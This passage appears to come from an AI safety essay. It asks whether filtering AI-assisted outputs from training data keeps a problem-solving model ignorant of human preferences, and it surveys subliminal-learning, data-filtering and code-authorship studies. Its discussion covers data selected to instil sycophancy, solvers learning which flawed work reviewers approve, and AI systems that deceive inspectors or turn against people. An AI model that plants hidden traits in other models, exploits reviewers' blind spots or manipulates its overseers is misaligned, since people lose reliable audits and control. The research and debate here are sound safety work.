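| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

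Preferences can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually small. It may be even smaller in practice, because the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the student models got worse at ordinary language.

To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher used each number. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the random lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the effect, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. The theory of repeated picking left open whether a model could learn anything general from how common each output is. At least in Pythia, the frequencies of some numbers were enough to change an answer about animals.

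Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they tuned students with low-rank adapters, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The effect also largely disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia when they retrained all the parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a strong effect in a Qwen model and hardly any in a Ministral one.

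All these experiments took a model that could already use language and trained it further on one teacher's data. A solver trained from scratch would learn from many AI tools at once, and their preferences might partly cancel out. Tang and colleagues also found that the number lists had little effect on students taken from an early stage of their original training. The risk is probably greatest for a developer who builds a solver on an existing open model, because the training data may include that model's own outputs.

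### A preference passed on by choice alone

The teachers in those experiments wrote the data themselves. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing experiment in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, where a model only selected images.

Researchers took 8,000 photographs with human-written captions and made eight nearly identical versions of each, with tiny differences in cropping, brightness, colour and compression. Four copies of a model trained to prefer owls acted as curators, keeping the version of each photograph that made the human caption most probable. A neutral group of curators did the same. The researchers then trained new student models on the same photographs and captions, so their training data differed only in which versions the curators had kept.

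In all four models that Kim and colleagues tried, the students of owl-loving curators leaned further towards owls than the students of neutral curators. In Qwen3-VL, they named owls in 39.1 percent of answers, compared with 28.6 percent for the neutral curators' students. In the other three models, the answers differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, although the underlying probabilities also shifted towards owls. Kim and colleagues also compared the owl-loving curators' students with students trained on random sets that differed from the neutral set by as many photographs. The owl-loving curators' students had the stronger owl preference in 235 of 240 comparisons.

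A choice among eight pictures carries at most 3 bits of information, so all 8,000 choices together carry at most 3 kilobytes. The choices still changed how students answered questions that came with no picture.

This shows that selection can pass on a preference when the content stays practically the same, but the curators and students began as copies of one model. An engineer has no such relationship to a solver, so it would be surprising if an engineer's love of owls reached a solver through the circuits the engineer kept. A preference for readable circuits is different because it changes the circuits in ways any model can learn.

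Selection can also work between unrelated models if the choices are strict enough. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced a method for picking out existing data that will give a model a chosen trait. The data consists of pairs of answers, one of which raters preferred. A scoring model calculates how strongly it favours the preferred answer, measured by the difference in log probability, and then repeats the calculation after receiving an instruction such as "flatter the user":

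score = lean towards the preferred answer with the instruction − lean without it.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using these scores to choose 25,000 pairs out of 740,000. Tuning on the chosen pairs made models more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear) than tuning on random pairs did. Similar effects also occur in student models that differ from the scoring model.

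Keeping one pair in 30 is much stricter selection than picking one circuit from four, and each pair included the rejected answer, which public code usually lacks. But sycophancy is far closer to a model of people than a liking for owls is, because a sycophantic system has to predict what its user would like to hear.

### What human-made work reveals

If a developer removed every adopted output, a model trained on general text could still learn a great deal about people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that ended in 2019, when there were hardly any adopted outputs. In a study published in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and had it predict how each had voted. Its predictions correlated with the participants' reported votes at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, an election held after its training data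 ended.

The task was easier than it sounds because the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which are usually enough to guess a vote. GPT-3 did much worse on people who leaned towards neither party. Still, a date cutoff clearly doesn't keep information about people out of a general model. Keeping it out of a solver would depend mainly on the solver's narrow subject matter.

Some evidence suggests that narrow training produces narrow abilities. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that started with no language ability and were trained on either mathematics or programming. They produced coherent reasoning in their own field but failed in the other. They probably learned little about voters, though they may have learned something about the people who write proofs and programs.

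Programs contain information about who wrote them. In 2015, Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues collected solutions from Google's Code Jam contest, where everyone works on the same problems. With nine programs from each of 1,600 programmers, their classifier matched programs to the right person 94 percent of the time. It relied partly on how people structure their code, so deleting comments and renaming variables wouldn't make the programmers anonymous. Caliskan and colleagues later picked the right programmer out of 100 with 96 percent accuracy from compiled machine code.

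Identifying one author out of 1,600 takes about 10.6 bits of information, while a choice among four circuits gives at most 2 bits. But the two kinds of information have different uses, since someone's habits in arranging loops are a poor guide to which mistakes they would overlook in another programmer's work.

Chemistry provides a clearer case of human habits distorting what a model learns. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Xiwen Jia and colleagues studied a family of crystals that chemists make from metal oxides and organic molecules called amines. They found that 17 percent of the amines appeared in 79 percent of the published compounds. The team ran 548 randomly generated experiments, and the popular amines succeeded no more often than the rest. Chemists seem to have favoured them largely because other chemists had used them.

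Models trained on the random experiments predicted results better than models trained on a larger set of experiments that chemists had chosen. Filtering out AI-assisted work would not have removed the chemists' bias, because that bias came from human choices. Randomising the experiments removed much of it and also improved the predictions. This method is attractive for training a solver wherever a laboratory or simulator can produce new data, but it can't remove the bias from a collection of old papers.

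Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "implicit human models" for what a system can learn from such evidence. They expect an abstract puzzle to reveal more about its designer's motives if the designer adapted it from a human problem. The difficulty is obvious in their transit example, because nobody can describe a good transit system without describing what passengers need. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on human text and video.

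### Leaving a subject out

Developers can make a model durably ignorant of some subjects by leaving them out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They removed documents related to biological weapons from some of the training sets. Their strongest filter was a crude one that dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main corpus.

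The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than guessing on a test of the missing biology that made them judge each answer separately. They also resisted further training on the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail much sooner.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep language models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens, which lets a model learn from the rest of an article. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods worked better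 on larger models, up to the largest they trained (1.8 billion parameters).

They also tested the effect of filter mistakes by deliberately flipping some of the filter's labels. A few extra errors made an accurate filter much less effective, but had a smaller effect on a filter that was already poor. A developer can partly make up for a poor filter by setting it to remove much more text. The model then has to learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text, which requires a larger model and somewhat reduces its general performance.

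### From biology to engineers' preferences

These results are encouraging, but preferences will probably be harder to remove than biology, because medical text contains recognizable medical words. Rathi and Radford's best classifier differed from their reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, whereas the best code detector in the earlier tests missed about half of the AI-involved files. A stricter threshold would also do more harm in a small field such as circuit design, where a developer probably can't spare half the data.

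Token filtering would in principle suit files that mix human and AI code, but detectors of AI-written code aren't yet accurate enough on individual lines. For now, a developer would mostly have to remove whole files, as in the document filtering that gave the much weaker result.

A solver may also learn more from a small leak than the leak's size would suggest, because the first few examples of something are often the most informative. The theory of repeated picking might instead suggest that learning shrinks in proportion to the leak. In the earlier calculation, 80 kept circuits were enough to show which of two kinds engineers prefer. If 1 percent of a million files are adopted outputs, that leaves 10,000, which is plenty for learning simple preferences.

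Some researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

Engineers' preference for readable code is a fairly general tendency that shows throughout human code, so removing AI-assisted files would hardly affect what a solver learns about it. A solver might also learn something more specific about reviewers, such as that maintainers rarely question a fix that comes with a long list of passing tests. If examples of this are mostly in AI-assisted pull requests, a filter has a better chance of keeping the solver from learning it.

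Filtering training data also does not restrict what a solver reads while it works. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the biology left out of their training data when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A solver that receives reviewers' comments on its earlier designs could likewise use them, whatever its developer had left out of the training data.

The biology experiments also measured success with an exam, but no standard exam exists for knowledge of what engineers approve of. A developer could start with Qi and colleagues' test, in which a model guesses which of two fixes maintainers merged. If a solver trained on filtered data did nearly as well as Claude Opus, the filter would have achieved little.

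### Objections to relying on ignorance

Some alignment researchers doubt that hiding information about people is a sound strategy, even if it works at first. In 2021, Paul Christiano argued against relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from increasingly capable AI systems. Anything people make reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them, so a capable system would always have some evidence to build on. He thought a moderate leak might be tolerable but was uneasy about depending on that, and preferred methods that would still be safe if the AI understood people well.

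Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but they note that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from a search tool. Their largest model was tiny compared with today's leading ones, so the experiments can't rule this out.

Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, objected for other reasons in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. Shah had more confidence in human oversight, especially feedback on an AI's reasoning as well as its final answers. Such feedback contains a lot of information about people, as Shah agreed, so a developer who wants a solver ignorant of people has to do without most of it. The solver might then reach its answers by methods that nobody understands. Shah also expected that an AI could learn to reason much more easily from people than by discovering good reasoning from scratch.

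Shah did see an advantage in a moderately capable AI knowing little about people, since it would struggle to deceive them. But a vastly more intelligent system might start to want resources, investigate the outside world, and learn about people quickly enough to turn against them. Shah considered the purely technical approach more frightening for such a system.

Garrabrant replied that ignorance about humans makes a system easier to inspect. With enough research, people might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about humans. If it is supposed to think about humans, inspectors must distinguish honest attempts to help from attempts to manipulate, and Garrabrant saw little hope of doing that reliably. A ban on all thinking about humans would be simpler to enforce.

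I find neither side's case decisive on the available evidence, but the work on programming style weakens Garrabrant's reply for ordinary code. A solver trained on human programs may well represent differences between authors simply because this helps it predict the next line. Inspectors would then find some information about people even in a harmless solver and would need to decide how much to allow. The reply is stronger for a system trained on simulations or machine-generated proofs, where inspectors should find less information about people.

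### The mistakes reviewers miss

The best argument for filtering holds even if a solver knows something about people. Adopted outputs are AI work that passed human review, including work that should have failed. Knowledge of which flaws get through is what most weakens an independent audit, and work made before people used AI tools contains little of it.

Qi and colleagues found nine useless or harmful fixes that maintainers had merged. A solver trained on the merged code would learn from these fixes just as it would from the successful ones, and might produce failures that look equally convincing. Random AI outputs would also contain failures, but maintainers would accept fewer of them.

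A solver can also learn mistakes from older human work, because maintainers accepted faulty code from people for decades. But human and AI mistakes may differ, and reviewers may not give them the same attention. The larger these differences are, the more a developer gains by removing adopted outputs.

In the transit example, half the designs were good, and planners approved 90 percent of the good ones. If planners also approve 50 percent of the bad designs from a solver trained on adopted outputs, 64 percent of approved designs are good. If filtering cuts the approval rate for bad designs to 10 percent, that share rises to 90 percent. But if the solver has already learned enough from older human work to get 40 percent of its bad designs approved, filtering raises the share only to 69 percent.

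A small experiment could measure these approval rates. Kim and colleagues needed only 8,000 choices to shift a model's preferences. If engineers took a minute to choose among four working circuits, making 8,000 choices would take about 133 hours. Researchers could train one small solver on the chosen circuits and another on random ones, have both produce new designs, and count how many faulty designs from each solver a new group of engineers approves.
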